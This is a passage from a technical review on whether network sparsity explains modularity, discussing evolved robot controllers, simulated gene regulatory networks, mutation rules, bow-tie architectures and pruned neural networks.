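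The traits also overlap, because the hidden-layer links account for 60% of whole-controller sparsity and the two sets of motor links for 10% each. The regression therefore has to separate a total from most of its parts. Mitchell-Olds and Shaw (1987) warn in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* that strong correlations between traits can seriously complicate conclusions about selection. There were also four measures of sparsity in each generation and only one of modularity. If all five gradients were equally noisy and independent, modularity would lose to at least one sparsity measure in every one of the ten generations about 11% of the time by luck.

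The fitness scores were very noisy because each robot had only two trials. When Livingston and colleagues tested their best evolved robot another 20 times, the standard deviation of the light it gathered was 74% of the mean, compared with only 52% across 20 trials of the ten different robots in the last generation. Luck therefore probably decided many of the rankings. This noise undermines a possible defence from Roberts and colleagues, who argue that when researchers measure every member of a population, the gradients are its actual values and not estimates from a sample.

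The reversal between generations 7 and 8 could easily be noise of this kind. Livingston and colleagues interpret it as stabilising selection, which favours intermediate values, but their regression contained only linear terms and so could not test directly for an intermediate optimum. Svensson notes that even in studies of wild populations, it is unclear how much of the apparent fluctuation in selection is sampling error. The strong positive gradients in generation 7 also can't explain the jump in fitness between generations 6 and 7, because selection in generation 7 affects which robots become the parents of generation 8.

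Livingston and colleagues report no control without selection for the Tadros, and one would have helped. Roberts and colleagues simulated three populations of six in which only mutation, mating and chance operated. Some traits still moved in one direction for several generations, and the changes between generations were as large as those in their own robots. All ten robots in the last generation of Tadros descended from just two of the random founders, seven of them from the same one. The 100 controllers are therefore not independent, so the p-values for the correlations are lower than they should be.

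### The integer overflow

The controllers also had a programming fault, which Livingston and colleagues discovered only after collecting the data. Each hidden node stored its value as a 16-bit integer, which can't go above 32,767. Links among the hidden nodes fed their values back in at every step, so the totals could grow quickly. Suppose two hidden nodes each receive an input of 250 at every step and add to it their own last value and the other's. Their values run 250, 750, 1,750 and so on, and pass the limit at the eighth step. From then on, the stored number no longer matches the sum, and the outputs swing across the whole range.

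According to Livingston and colleagues, the fault occurred whenever a hidden node had a link to itself. Only 0.14% of random controllers have no such links, so the fault probably affected every robot in the experiment.

Some information from the sensors still reached the steering output. Livingston and colleagues measured the normalised mutual information between the two in the best evolved robot. On this scale, 0 means two signals are unrelated and 1 means each determines the other. The result was only 0.0007 to 0.0017, but that is about a hundred times larger than the values for the flapping output, which had no links in this robot. In a simulation without the feedback links, the steering signal followed the sensors closely.

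The fault changes how to interpret selection for sparsity in this experiment. The best random robot happened to have no links to the flapping output, and most of its descendants also lacked them. Livingston and colleagues suggest that this helped by cutting off one of two noisy signals. It may also have helped by keeping the tail flapping at its maximum of five beats per second, whereas a controlled tail can slow to 1.7. In either case, the links were harmful because of where they ran, which resembles the rival explanations for modularity more than a connection cost.

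The evidence from the hand-built controller is ambiguous for the same reason. This controller gathered the most light of any swimming robot, and its results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 17% of the mean. But it had no links among its hidden nodes and so no overflow. Testing whether its modules helped would require comparing it with a non-modular controller that also had few links and no feedback.

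### The part of the sparsity explanation at stake

Livingston and colleagues planned to reject the hypothesis if its predictions failed, and the prediction that sparsity and modularity would rise did fail. But that prediction also assumed that selection for performance would make the controllers sparser. The controllers did not become sparser, so the failure counts mainly against this assumption and is little evidence against the sparsity explanation itself.

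The experiment also had no connection cost, so it can't test whether such a cost leads evolution to modular solutions. It does address the claim that selection can change modularity without favouring it directly, but its evidence for that claim is suggestive at best.

The first generation also provides a rough comparison with random networks of similar density. Q showed no trend, so the evolved controllers were apparently about as modular as the random ones. Espinosa-Soto's criterion requires this if sparsity is enough to explain their modularity. But the test is easy to pass after so little evolution, since the best evolved controller still shared 54 of its 60 weights with its random ancestor.

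Much sparser Tadros would not necessarily be modular. According to Livingston and colleagues, a Tadro can find a light using only one sensor and one motor signal. In this controller, that takes one link from a sensor to a hidden node and another from that node to the steering output. Such a network has a sparsity of 0.97 and a Q of 0. If it gathered as much light as the hand-built four-link controller, a connection cost would favour it, and the robots would lose their modules by becoming sparser.

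## Gene networks compared with equally sparse random ones

The density of the Tadro controllers barely changed, so they provided little evidence of how sparsity affects modularity. Espinosa-Soto varied density and task separately in simulated gene networks, and normalised each network's modularity score against shuffled versions of the same network.

### Twelve networks from plants and animals

If sparsity were sufficient to explain modularity, real gene networks would be about as modular as their shuffled versions. Espinosa-Soto tested this in 12 networks, with between 5 and 94 nodes, that other researchers had used to model development in plants, insects, nematodes, sea urchins and mammals. Each network can settle into several stable patterns of gene activity, which correspond to different types of cell or organ.

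All 12 had positive normalised scores. These are the highest, the lowest and one in between:

| Network | Nodes | Links | Q | Average Q when shuffled | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sea urchin embryo | 79 | 209 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 11.26 |
| *Arabidopsis* flower organs | 15 | 43 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 2.90 |
| Maturing B cells (immune cells) | 22 | 39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

If each network were equally likely to score above or below zero, the probability of 12 positive scores would be 0.5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Six of the networks score above 2. The other six score between 0.39 and 1.64, so none of those six is strong evidence alone.

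Sparsity is therefore unlikely to explain all the modularity of these networks, but it could still explain most of it. Their average Q is 0.40. Their shuffled versions, which have the same degrees but random wiring, average 0.32, almost four-fifths as much.

In at least one network, that of the *Arabidopsis* flower, the modules also seem to correspond to developmental decisions. The search for the best division found three modules. Espinosa-Soto matches one to whether a growing tip makes a flower, another to whether an organ is reproductive, and the third to whether the B genes, which separate petals and stamens from sepals and carpels, are active. This interpretation came after the search, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

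It isn't clear how representative the 12 networks are. Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, collected 122 expert-built gene network models with a median of 23 genes. They note that such models include only the genes involved in the process the researchers chose to study. Kadelka, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity of biological systems*, suspect that biologists tend to choose processes that form a single module. Only 30 of the 122 models contained more than one module of at least two genes, although they define modules by feedback loops instead of Q. If the 12 networks have the same bias, the survey may underestimate how modular gene networks are as a whole.

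Other choices may have raised the scores. Espinosa-Soto left out maternal and ubiquitous factors from the sea urchin network, and housekeeping factors from a network for immune cells called macrophages. Factors like these may affect genes in many modules, so removing them could make a network look more modular. These two networks have the highest scores of the 12.

The networks may not be fully independent either, because the same genes can appear in several models. *AKT*, for example, appears in 33 of the 122 models in the larger collection. The survey also has no comparison group of networks that produce only one activity pattern, so it can't show that the need for several patterns caused the modularity. Espinosa-Soto used simulations to address that question.

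### The ten-gene model

Each of the ten genes in the model is either active or inactive. A link from one gene to another either activates or represses its target. At every step, each of a gene's regulators pushes it in one direction:

- An active activator or an inactive repressor pushes the gene towards being active.
- An inactive activator or an active repressor pushes it towards being inactive.

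The majority determines the gene's next state, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The network repeats this until it settles into a stable activity pattern or a repeating cycle. The starting state represents signals from outside the network, such as those from neighbouring cells, so the same network can produce different patterns in different parts of an organism.

Selection favours networks that reliably reach one or more target patterns. An individual has 100 cells, and each cell starts from a target pattern in which every gene has a 5% chance of being in the wrong state. About 40% of cells therefore start with at least one error that the network has to correct. When there are two targets, half the cells have to reach one and half the other. Fitness is the product of the scores for the two targets, so a network can't achieve high fitness by producing only one.

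A parameter called γ controls sparsity. Mutation pulls the number of links towards

$$\gamma N^2$$

where N is the number of genes. With γ at 0.3, mutation alone would give a network about 30 of its 100 possible links. A gene with more than three regulators then tends to lose links, and one with fewer tends to gain them. There is no connection cost.

In the main experiment, 500 populations of 200 networks each evolved for 2,000 generations to produce one pattern, then for 8,000 generations to produce that pattern and a second one. Five of the ten genes have the same state in both patterns, and the other five have opposite states. The hypothesis predicts that these two sets will become modules, so Espinosa-Soto scored that division instead of searching for the best one. In the 475 populations that adapted well to both stages, the mean normalised score rose from −0.14 to 2.57.

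### Why links between the two sets become harmful

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner had proposed in 2010 that links between steady genes and switching genes interfere with producing both patterns. The rules of the model show how. Consider what a link does when the network is in each pattern:

- If it joins two steady genes, it pushes its target the same way in both patterns, which is what the target needs.
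- If it joins two switching genes, its push reverses between the patterns, but so does the state its target needs.
- If it joins a steady gene and a switching gene, only one end changes. A link that supports its target in one pattern must oppose it in the other, whether it activates or represses.

Links within a set can therefore help in both patterns if they have the right sign, while links between the sets can help in only one. When selection favours a single pattern, a link between any two genes can be useful.

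This explains the results of Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's controls. Modularity did not rise when selection favoured only one pattern, or when there was no selection. It also did not rise when selection favoured two patterns in which all ten genes had opposite states, even though every population evolved networks that could produce both. In that case every gene is a switching gene, so no link has to oppose its target in either pattern. Selecting for a third pattern that divided the genes into smaller groups increased both modularity and the number of modules.

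These controls are especially useful for testing the sparsity explanation because the same mutation rule kept the networks sparse in all of them. Modules evolved only when the two patterns divided the genes into a set that switches and a set that doesn't, so sparsity and the need for two patterns were not enough to produce modules.

The 2010 model measured fitness on 500 randomly disturbed starting states, which made the scores noisy, so noise was another possible cause of the modularity. *Resolving Anomalies in the Behaviour of a Modularity Inducing Problem Domain* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2021) calculated fitness exactly from all 1,024 possible disturbances, weighted by probability. Modularity still evolved, so it comes from the task and not from noise.

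The exact calculation also resolved a puzzle from the group's earlier work. In *Why don't the modules dominate*, cutting every link between the two sets seemed to improve 24 of 40 highly fit networks, but evolution hadn't removed those links. When Qin and colleagues repeated the test on 100 new networks, cutting the links appeared to help 36 under the noisy measure but helped only 7 under the exact one. By the end of a run, removing all the remaining links between the sets usually doesn't help. Other links may compensate for them.

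### Modules in dense networks

Espinosa-Soto tested whether sparsity is necessary by repeating the experiment at six values of γ, from 0.2 to 0.7. Even at 0.7, selection for the second pattern raised the mean score from 0.07 to 1.29. These networks had an average of 70.6 links out of 100, so they had not become modular by losing links. At the other values of γ, the average number of links was also within 1.4 of the number expected from mutation alone.

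Mutation might have been adding links as fast as selection removed them. To check, Espinosa-Soto ran 125 populations in which mutation was equally likely to add or remove a link. Without selection, these networks averaged about 50 links. After selection for both patterns, they averaged 60, and their score had risen from −0.08 to 1.88. Selection for a second pattern doesn't seem to favour sparse networks in this model.

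Qin and colleagues did find a loss of links in one case, where the networks started out perfectly modular and with the highest possible fitness. Under selection for both patterns, these networks ended with an average of 17.8 links, compared with 23.4 without selection. But they had no links between modules to begin with and remained almost completely modular, so the missing links must have come from inside the modules, and their loss made the networks sparser but not more modular.

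The score of 1.29 shows that dense networks can become more modular than expected by chance, but the effect is small. If 70 links were placed at random, about 35 would fall inside the two sets, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. A score of 1.29 corresponds to about 38 links inside the sets, three more than expected by chance. With 30 links, 15 would be expected inside the sets by chance, and the score of 2.57 corresponds to about 21.

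A network with 70 links can't be very modular, because the two sets have room for only 50 internal links and at least 20 must run between them. If the degrees are balanced, the predicted division can't have a Q above 50/70 − 1/2 = 0.21, while a network with 30 links could reach 0.5. Sparsity is therefore necessary for a high raw Q, but selection can shift links into the right groups without it. If modules are defined as groups with few links between them, the 70-link networks arguably have none.

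Dense networks also had more trouble adapting. The number of populations that adapted well to both stages fell from 485 out of 500 at γ = 0.2 to 293 at γ = 0.7. The scores for dense networks come only from the successful populations, although Espinosa-Soto reports similar results when the others are included.

### Halving the number of links

The third possibility is that sparsity amplifies another cause of modularity. Espinosa-Soto tested this by letting populations evolve for 10,000 generations with γ at 0.4, then for another 10,000 with γ at 0.2. Lowering γ cut the expected number of links from 40 to 20. Each population's task stayed the same. One set of populations had to produce two patterns, and another had to produce only one.

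| Selection for | Mean normalised score, 40 expected links | Mean normalised score, 20 expected links |
|---|---|---|
| Two patterns | 2.17 | 2.89 |
| One pattern | −0.44 | −0.63 |

The sparser networks were more modular when selection favoured two patterns, and the difference was highly significant, but there was no sign of an increase when selection favoured one. The values in the two rows aren't directly comparable. A single pattern doesn't predict particular modules, so for those networks Espinosa-Soto searched for the best division instead of scoring the two sets.

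The populations selected for two patterns also had an extra 10,000 generations to improve, and a control that stayed at 40 links would have shown how much this mattered. The extra time probably isn't the main reason for the increase, because modularity also rose more in sparser networks in the earlier experiment, where all populations had the same amount of time.

The weak step in the sparsity explanation is the assumption that sparse networks that solve a task are about as modular as sparse networks in general. Here, networks that solved the one-pattern task were somewhat less modular than random networks with the same degrees (the negative scores in the second row), while networks that solved the two-pattern task were much more modular.

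By contrast, the raw scores probably rose. Judging by random ten-gene networks, halving the links would have raised the raw Q of the one-pattern networks from about 0.16 to about 0.24. A researcher who looked only at raw Q would have concluded that sparsity made these networks more modular.

Espinosa-Soto suggests two reasons why sparsity helps when selection favours two patterns. Dense networks have more links between the sets, so those links are harder to clear away. They also have more links within the sets, which can compensate for the harmful links between them.

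The second reason is that, under the majority rule, selection against a harmful link is weaker when a gene has many other regulators. Suppose a steady gene has two regulators in its own set and one in the other set. In the pattern where the outside link is harmful, the gene still reaches the right state, by two pushes to one. But if one of its inside regulators starts in the wrong state, the majority reverses and the gene switches when it shouldn't. Without the outside link, there would be a tie, and the gene would stay as it was. Now suppose the gene has six inside regulators and one outside. A single error still leaves a majority of five to two for the right state, so removing the outside link makes no difference.

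Like sparsity, more frequent errors can amplify the effect of selection on modularity. When Espinosa-Soto raised the chance that each gene starts in the wrong state from 1% to 5%, the mean score under selection for two patterns rose from 2.01 to 2.64, nearly as large an effect as halving the links. In a related experiment, more frequent errors also raised modularity without making the networks sparser. This may be because, as in the example above, an outside link does damage only when something else goes wrong, so frequent errors expose it to selection more often.

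### How general the results are

The simulations don't test a connection cost. Mutation kept the networks sparse whether or not their links were useful, while a cost would make networks with fewer links fitter. The results show how sparsity affects modularity in this model, but a cost might also affect modularity in other ways.

Most of the simulated networks were also very small. Espinosa-Soto found the same amplifying effect with 16 genes, and Espinosa-Soto and Wagner found that a second pattern increased modularity with 20. But in Qin and colleagues' experience, methods that sample disturbances at random seem unable to produce modularity or high fitness with 20 or more genes. They attribute this to noise in the scores, because highly fit modular networks of that size do exist. The simulations provide little evidence about networks as large as the sea urchin's.

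Changing the details of the model can also make the effect disappear. Shin and MacCarthy (2015), in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites whose gene networks evolved in response to each other. Among other differences from Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's model, links and gene activity could take any value in a range, and the targets changed over time. They tried several mixtures of the two models, but modularity did not increase in any of them. They concluded that modularity evolves only under very specific conditions. Espinosa-Soto later found that sparsity still had its amplifying effect when links could vary continuously in strength, so continuous links alone probably don't explain the failures.

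A network does not need separate modules to perform two functions. In *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits*, Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues (2017) surveyed simulated circuits that can switch between two functions, both of which depend on every gene. In Espinosa-Soto's model, half of the genes have to stay the same while the other half switch, which favours separate modules. Tasks that need all the genes for both functions may not favour them.

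### How a defender of the sparsity explanation could reply

A defender could point out that Clune and colleagues attributed modularity to selection for performance combined with a connection cost, and that Espinosa-Soto didn't test a cost. This matters because, under a connection cost, losing a useless link makes a network fitter while losing an important one usually makes it less fit, so links aren't removed at random. In the two-pattern task, links between the sets are likely to be among the least useful, since they help in one pattern and harm in the other.

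A connection cost could also remove links that selection for performance leaves in place. In the example of the gene with seven regulators, the outside link did no damage after a single error, so selection for performance favored removing it only weakly, if at all. A connection cost would make removing it an advantage. Such a cost might therefore increase modularity more than Espinosa-Soto's mutation rule does, even at the same final density.

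Qin and colleagues doubt that a connection cost works this way in nature, because a cost that is too strong produces tiny networks that perform badly and one that is too weak has little effect. Clune and colleagues avoided this problem with an algorithm that compares networks across the whole population, which has no obvious counterpart in natural selection. The cost may not need such precise tuning, though, since both weak and strong costs raised modularity on the fixed retina task.

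A second reply is that normalised scores correct for sparsity, and so remove the effect that the sparsity explanation predicts, which is that sparse networks are more modular simply because they are sparse. On this view, the important result of the survey is that shuffled networks reach almost four-fifths of the observed Q. This is a fair defence of sparsity as an explanation of raw Q, but it doesn't help to explain modules that match a task.

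The argument about costs is stronger, but it implies that sparsity alone doesn't explain the modularity. If a cost creates modules by removing the least useful links, which links go depends on the task, and a network could lose just as many links without becoming as modular. To test this, one could add a cost on the number of links to Espinosa-Soto's model and compare selection for one pattern with selection for two. If the cost raised normalised modularity scores only under selection for two patterns, it would be another amplifier of the effect of that selection. If it also raised them under selection for one pattern, the cost would be producing modularity that neither sparsity nor a conflict between patterns could explain.

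## Mutation rules that make networks sparse without a cost

In the ten-gene simulations, Espinosa-Soto chose how many links mutation would pull each network towards. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo, Tlusty and Alon also used no connection cost, but their mutations have no target number of links. Mutation only changes the strength of each link, and the way it changes them determines whether the networks become sparse or stay dense.

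### Adding and multiplying

Most simulations of evolution use sum-rule mutations, which add a random number to a link's strength. Product-rule mutations multiply the strength by a random number instead. In most of the group's product-rule runs, that number came from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

Suppose a network has a link of strength 0.01. If a typical sum-rule mutation adds or subtracts 0.1, the link becomes 0.11 or −0.09, about ten times as strong. A typical product-rule mutation changes it by 10%, to 0.011 or 0.009. To grow from 0.01 to 1, the link needs ten upward steps under the sum rule but 49 under the product rule. A link of strength 0 stays at 0 under the product rule, but other links only approach 0 and never reach it. The researchers therefore counted a link as absent if its strength was below 0.1% of the average value in the goal.

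The product rule also tends to weaken links. Multiplying by 0.5 is as likely as multiplying by 1.5, and applying both leaves a link at 75% of its original strength. This bias speeds up the loss of links, but the researchers still found sparse solutions with a symmetric version of the rule, in which doubling a link's strength is as likely as halving it.

### Why strengths collect near zero

To explain this, the researchers analysed a network with only two strengths, x and y, whose fitness is

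$$F = -(x + y - 1)^2$$

Every point on the line x + y = 1 is equally fit, but only (0, 1) and (1, 0) are sparse. Under the sum rule, a population that reaches the line spreads along it with no bias toward any point.

Under the product rule, the logarithm of each strength takes the random walk, because multiplying a number adds to its logarithm. A 10% mutation moves x by 0.05 when x is 0.5, but only 0.001 when x is 0.01. Populations therefore move slowly near the ends of the line and collect there. Selection stops the strengths from growing much larger than the goal requires, but nothing stops their logarithms from falling, so the symmetric rule works too.

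The sparse ends have no fitness advantage and are slightly more fragile. If a product-rule mutation hits one of the two links at random, the average loss of fitness is 0.005 at (0, 1) and 0.0025 at (0.5, 0.5). Selection for robustness therefore can't explain the sparsity in this example.

In gene networks, selection for robustness can favour sparsity. *Survival of the sparsest* (Leclerc, 2008) argued that earlier simulations had found dense networks more robust because they overlooked the drawbacks of complexity. Each additional link is one more target for mutation. At a fixed mutation rate per link, a network with 70 links suffers 3.5 times as many mutations as one with 20. When Leclerc let the number of links evolve, selection favoured sparse networks, although fitness included no explicit connection cost. But a network can be too sparse, because a gene that depends on a single link can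 fail after one mutation. *Estimating optimal sparseness of developmental gene networks using a semi-quantitative model* (2017) therefore argues that intermediate sparsity is best.

### Do real mutations multiply?

The physical argument for the product rule is based on binding energy. Several small molecular interactions hold a gene-regulating protein to a short stretch of DNA. A mutation changes one or two of these interactions, so the effects of mutations on the binding energy approximately add up. Binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so the effects on strength multiply.

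Measurements support the first step fairly well. *Quantitative analysis of EGR proteins binding to DNA* (2005) tested six versions of a protein on six DNA sites. An additive model fitted well for any one protein or any one site, but no single model fitted every combination. *The genetic architecture of protein stability* (2024) found that summing the energies of individual mutations predicts the stability of a folded protein very well, even when tens of mutations combine. This is evidence about folding, and only indirect evidence about the links between genes.

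Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues (2010) simulated this physics in *Distribution of essential interactions in model gene regulatory networks under mutation-selection balance*. They represented each protein and each binding site as a string of 10 to 15 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Each mismatch between the two strings multiplies the strength of the link by a fixed factor, measured at between about 0.05 and 0.37.

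Most mutations to a good binding site make it worse. If a 12-letter site has three mismatches, a random change of one letter adds a mismatch 75% of the time and removes one only 8% of the time. Burda and colleagues found that networks selected for a target pattern of gene activity evolved to have close to the minimum number of links that could produce it.

Their explanation is that a strong link requires a close match between two strings, which is rare by chance. So only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that produce a working network encode a dense one, even though far more dense networks than sparse ones can do the job. The sparsity explanation requires sparse solutions to be common, and whether they are depends on whether one counts networks or the sequences that encode them.

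### The matrix model

Friedlander's group used a simpler model with three layers: signals, proteins that respond to the signals, and genes that the proteins regulate. Each layer has D nodes. A matrix B holds the strengths of the links from signals to proteins, and a matrix A holds those from proteins to genes, so there are 2D² possible links. The product AB gives the total effect of each signal on each gene. Selection favours networks in which this product is close to a goal matrix G:

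$$F = -\lVert AB - G \rVert$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the squares of all the elements, so the best possible fitness is 0. In each generation, the simulation copied a population of 500 networks, mutated about a tenth of the networks, and chose the survivors, usually through tournaments between four networks.

A goal is modular if each group of signals affects its own group of genes and no others. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, lactose switches on one set of genes and DNA damage switches on another. The most modular goal is a diagonal matrix, in which each signal affects a single gene.

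A modular goal doesn't require a modular network. With two nodes per layer, all three of these pairs of matrices meet the same diagonal goal exactly:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

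The first pair has all eight possible links. Signal 1 reaches gene 2 by two routes, with strengths of 1 and −1, which cancel out. The last pair has four links, which form two separate chains. Almost any choice of A has a matching B that meets the goal, so modular solutions are a vanishingly small share of all solutions.

Other goals have different sparsest solutions:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

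In the second of these goals, both genes need the same response, so all the signals can pass through one protein.

| Goal | Solution | Links | Separate parts | Best Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Dense | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagonal | Intermediate | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Diagonal | Sparsest | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| No zeros, different responses | Sparsest | 6 | 1 | 0.17 |
| No zeros, identical responses | Sparsest | 4 | 1 | 0 |

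### What evolved under each rule

Both mutation rules produced networks that met the goal. The sum rule gave dense networks for every goal. For goals in which no gene's response is a combination of the others, the product rule gave networks with as many missing links as the goal allowed. If such a goal has no zeros, the maximum is normally D² − D missing links, where D is the number of nodes per layer. Each zero in the goal allows one more missing link. With four nodes per layer, a goal with no zeros therefore needs 20 of the 32 possible links, while a diagonal goal needs only eight.

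Some special goals allow more missing links than this formula predicts. One such goal is a four-by-four Hadamard matrix, in which every element is 1 or −1. It needs only 16 links.

For diagonal goals, the researchers measured modularity as

$$M = 1 - \frac{\langle |n| \rangle}{\langle |d| \rangle}$$

where ⟨|d|⟩ is the average size of the D largest elements of each matrix and ⟨|n|⟩ is the average size of the rest. A diagonal matrix scores 1, and a matrix whose elements are all the same size scores 0. On a four-by-four diagonal goal, the product rule produced nearly diagonal matrices, with M close to its maximum, while the sum rule produced non-modular ones. When the goal consisted of two separate blocks, the product rule produced networks with the same two blocks.

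M is nearly a measure of sparsity, because it ignores where the large elements are. The four-link network for identical responses would also score 1, although all its links meet at one protein. This doesn't matter when the goal is diagonal, because that network couldn't meet such a goal, but M can't show whether sparse networks are modular in general.

A network made of separate modules cannot meet a goal with no zeros, however sparse it is. If A and B split into the same separate blocks, their product does too, so it has zeros wherever a signal and a gene belong to different blocks. In the simulations, the product rule solved goals without zeros using two triangular matrices, one full matrix and one diagonal matrix, or something in between.

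Separate modules thus needed both a modular goal and a mutation rule that removed links. Under the sum rule, networks met the modular goal but were dense, and with goals that had no zeros, networks were sparse but didn't form separate modules. No run included a connection cost, so the modules can't have come from some other effect of a cost. This is good evidence for one part of the sparsity explanation, that making networks sparse can by itself produce modules on a modular task, even when modular solutions are extremely rare.

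### Matching the number of links

As with the two retina tasks, density could explain a difference in Q between these goals, because a diagonal goal needs far fewer links than a general one. A fairer test would use two goals that need the same number of links.

Two goals can each have four signals and four genes, with each signal affecting two genes, but differ in how the signals overlap. In the first goal, signals 1 and 2 affect genes 1 and 2, while signals 3 and 4 affect genes 3 and 4. In the second, the signals overlap in a ring: signal 1 affects genes 1 and 2, signal 2 affects genes 2 and 3, signal 3 affects genes 3 and 4, and signal 4 affects genes 4 and 1. For almost any choice of strengths, the sparsest solution to either goal has 12 links. The solution to the first goal has two separate parts and a Q of 0.50. The solution to the second is a single connected network, but its Q is still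 0.42.

If the product rule found these solutions, most of the raw Q in this pair would not depend on whether the goal was modular, but the goal would determine whether the network split into separate modules.

### When the rule fails, and when adding is enough

The product rule works only if selection is neither too strict nor too weak. When selection is very strict, populations can't escape from non-modular solutions because they would have to pass through less fit networks. When it is very weak, the networks become sparse but perform badly.

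The sum rule can also produce sparse networks if strengths can't be negative. In the dense solution above, the unwanted effect of signal 1 on gene 2 disappeared because a positive route cancelled a negative one. Without negative strengths, routes can't cancel, so every unwanted route must have a strength of 0. Every exact solution for a diagonal goal is then modular because of the task and the ban on negative links. Real gene networks contain both activating and repressing links, so this exception probably matters little in biology.

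### Sparse networks with a shared bottleneck

Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of bow-tie architectures in biology*, studied a larger case similar to the identical-responses example. They applied the same mutation rules to goals whose outputs depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. The number of these combinations is the goal's rank. A bow-tie network has many inputs and outputs but only a few nodes in a middle layer.

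In networks with five layers of six nodes, the product rule narrowed the middle layer to the rank of the goal in about 80% of runs, while the sum rule did so in only 3% to 6%. If the goal had full rank, no bow tie remained at the end. Friedlander and colleagues also tried a nonlinear task with a four-pixel retina and four outputs that depended on only two features of the image. The middle layer narrowed to two nodes in 75% of runs with the product rule and 45% with the sum rule, so the choice of rule made less difference on this task.

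These networks lost links through the same process as the modular ones, but their goal led to a shared bottleneck instead of separate modules. In a three-layer network with four nodes per layer, a diagonal goal and a goal with identical responses each need eight links. The sparsest solution has a Q of 0.75 for the diagonal goal and 0 for the goal with identical responses.

In deeper networks, Q reflects this difference less clearly, because layers alone can raise Q, as in the earlier twenty-layer example. The sparsest five-layer bow tie with six inputs, six outputs and a single route through the middle has a Q of about 0.43 when split into an input side and an output side.

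### The starting strengths

Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, repeated the bow-tie simulations and found that the initial link strengths mattered more than the goal. On their measure of the overall strength of a network's input–output matrix, the goal was 60. When networks started at 0.01, a narrow middle layer appeared early in evolution whatever the goal's rank, and the rank only determined whether the layer lasted. When networks started at 40, no narrow layer appeared, even briefly and even for the simplest goals.

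They explain the early bottleneck with an equation in which each link grows in proportion to its own strength. If all the links start far too weak, selection favours strengthening all of them, but the stronger ones grow faster. A middle node whose links start twice as strong starts growing rapidly in about half the time. It soon carries nearly all the signal, which removes most of the pressure to strengthen the other nodes' links. If the links start strong, the network reaches the goal before these differences build up.

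Itoh and colleagues analysed each network once its population had come close to the goal, so their results don't rule out the slow later loss of links that the two-strength analysis predicts. Starting strengths may also matter less for modules than for bow ties. Most of the simulations in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* began with weak links, but the paper reports that its conclusions also held when the starting strengths ranged up to 1, close to the size of the largest elements in the goal.

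## Larger artificial networks with density-matched comparisons

In the matrix model, the mutation rule determined whether networks became sparse. Most artificial neural networks learn by gradient descent instead of mutation and selection. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, each by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Hardly any weight becomes exactly zero, so the network keeps nearly all its links unless researchers intervene.

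The most direct intervention is pruning, which deletes the weakest links and trains the rest further, usually in several rounds. Pruning lets researchers choose the final density. Another option is to add a penalty to the error that training minimises. The three main penalties are

$$\text{L1: } \lambda \sum |w|, \qquad \text{L2: } \lambda \sum w^2, \qquad \text{length: } \lambda \sum d\,|w|$$

where w is a link's weight, d is the distance between the units it joins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. L1 pushes every weight towards zero equally hard, so weights that don't help end up close to zero. The push from L2 shrinks with the weight. At a weight of 0.01 it is fifty times weaker than the push from L1, so L2 tends to leave many small weights in place. L1 is therefore closer to Clune and colleagues' cost on the number of links.

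### Trained networks and their shuffled versions

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) made the kind of density-matched comparison that the retina experiments lacked. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise small images of handwritten digits or clothing. Halfway through training they began pruning links, and continued until only 10% were left.

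Filan and colleagues measured modularity with the n-cut. For each group of neurons, they calculated the share of the connection strength at those neurons that leads out of the group, then added up the shares. They divided every network into 12 groups, so completely separate groups would score 0 and equal groups picked at random would score about 11. Unlike with Q, a lower n-cut means a more modular network.

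For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer of each trained network 50 times. This preserves the network's density, layers and set of weights, but not each neuron's degree. It avoids the false comparisons that can result from ordinary shuffles of layered networks.

| Trained on | Links kept | N-cut | Average n-cut when shuffled | Networks more modular than all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
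| Digits | 100% | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits | 10% | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with dropout | 10% | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, with an L1 penalty | 10% | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Random images, not learned | 10% | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, memorised | 10% | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut of the digit networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffled versions by 0.98. A random arrangement of the surviving weights would therefore have produced about 86% of the gain in modularity. The figure is 88% for the clothing networks and 65% for digit networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. These results are good support for sparsity as an explanation of raw modularity scores.

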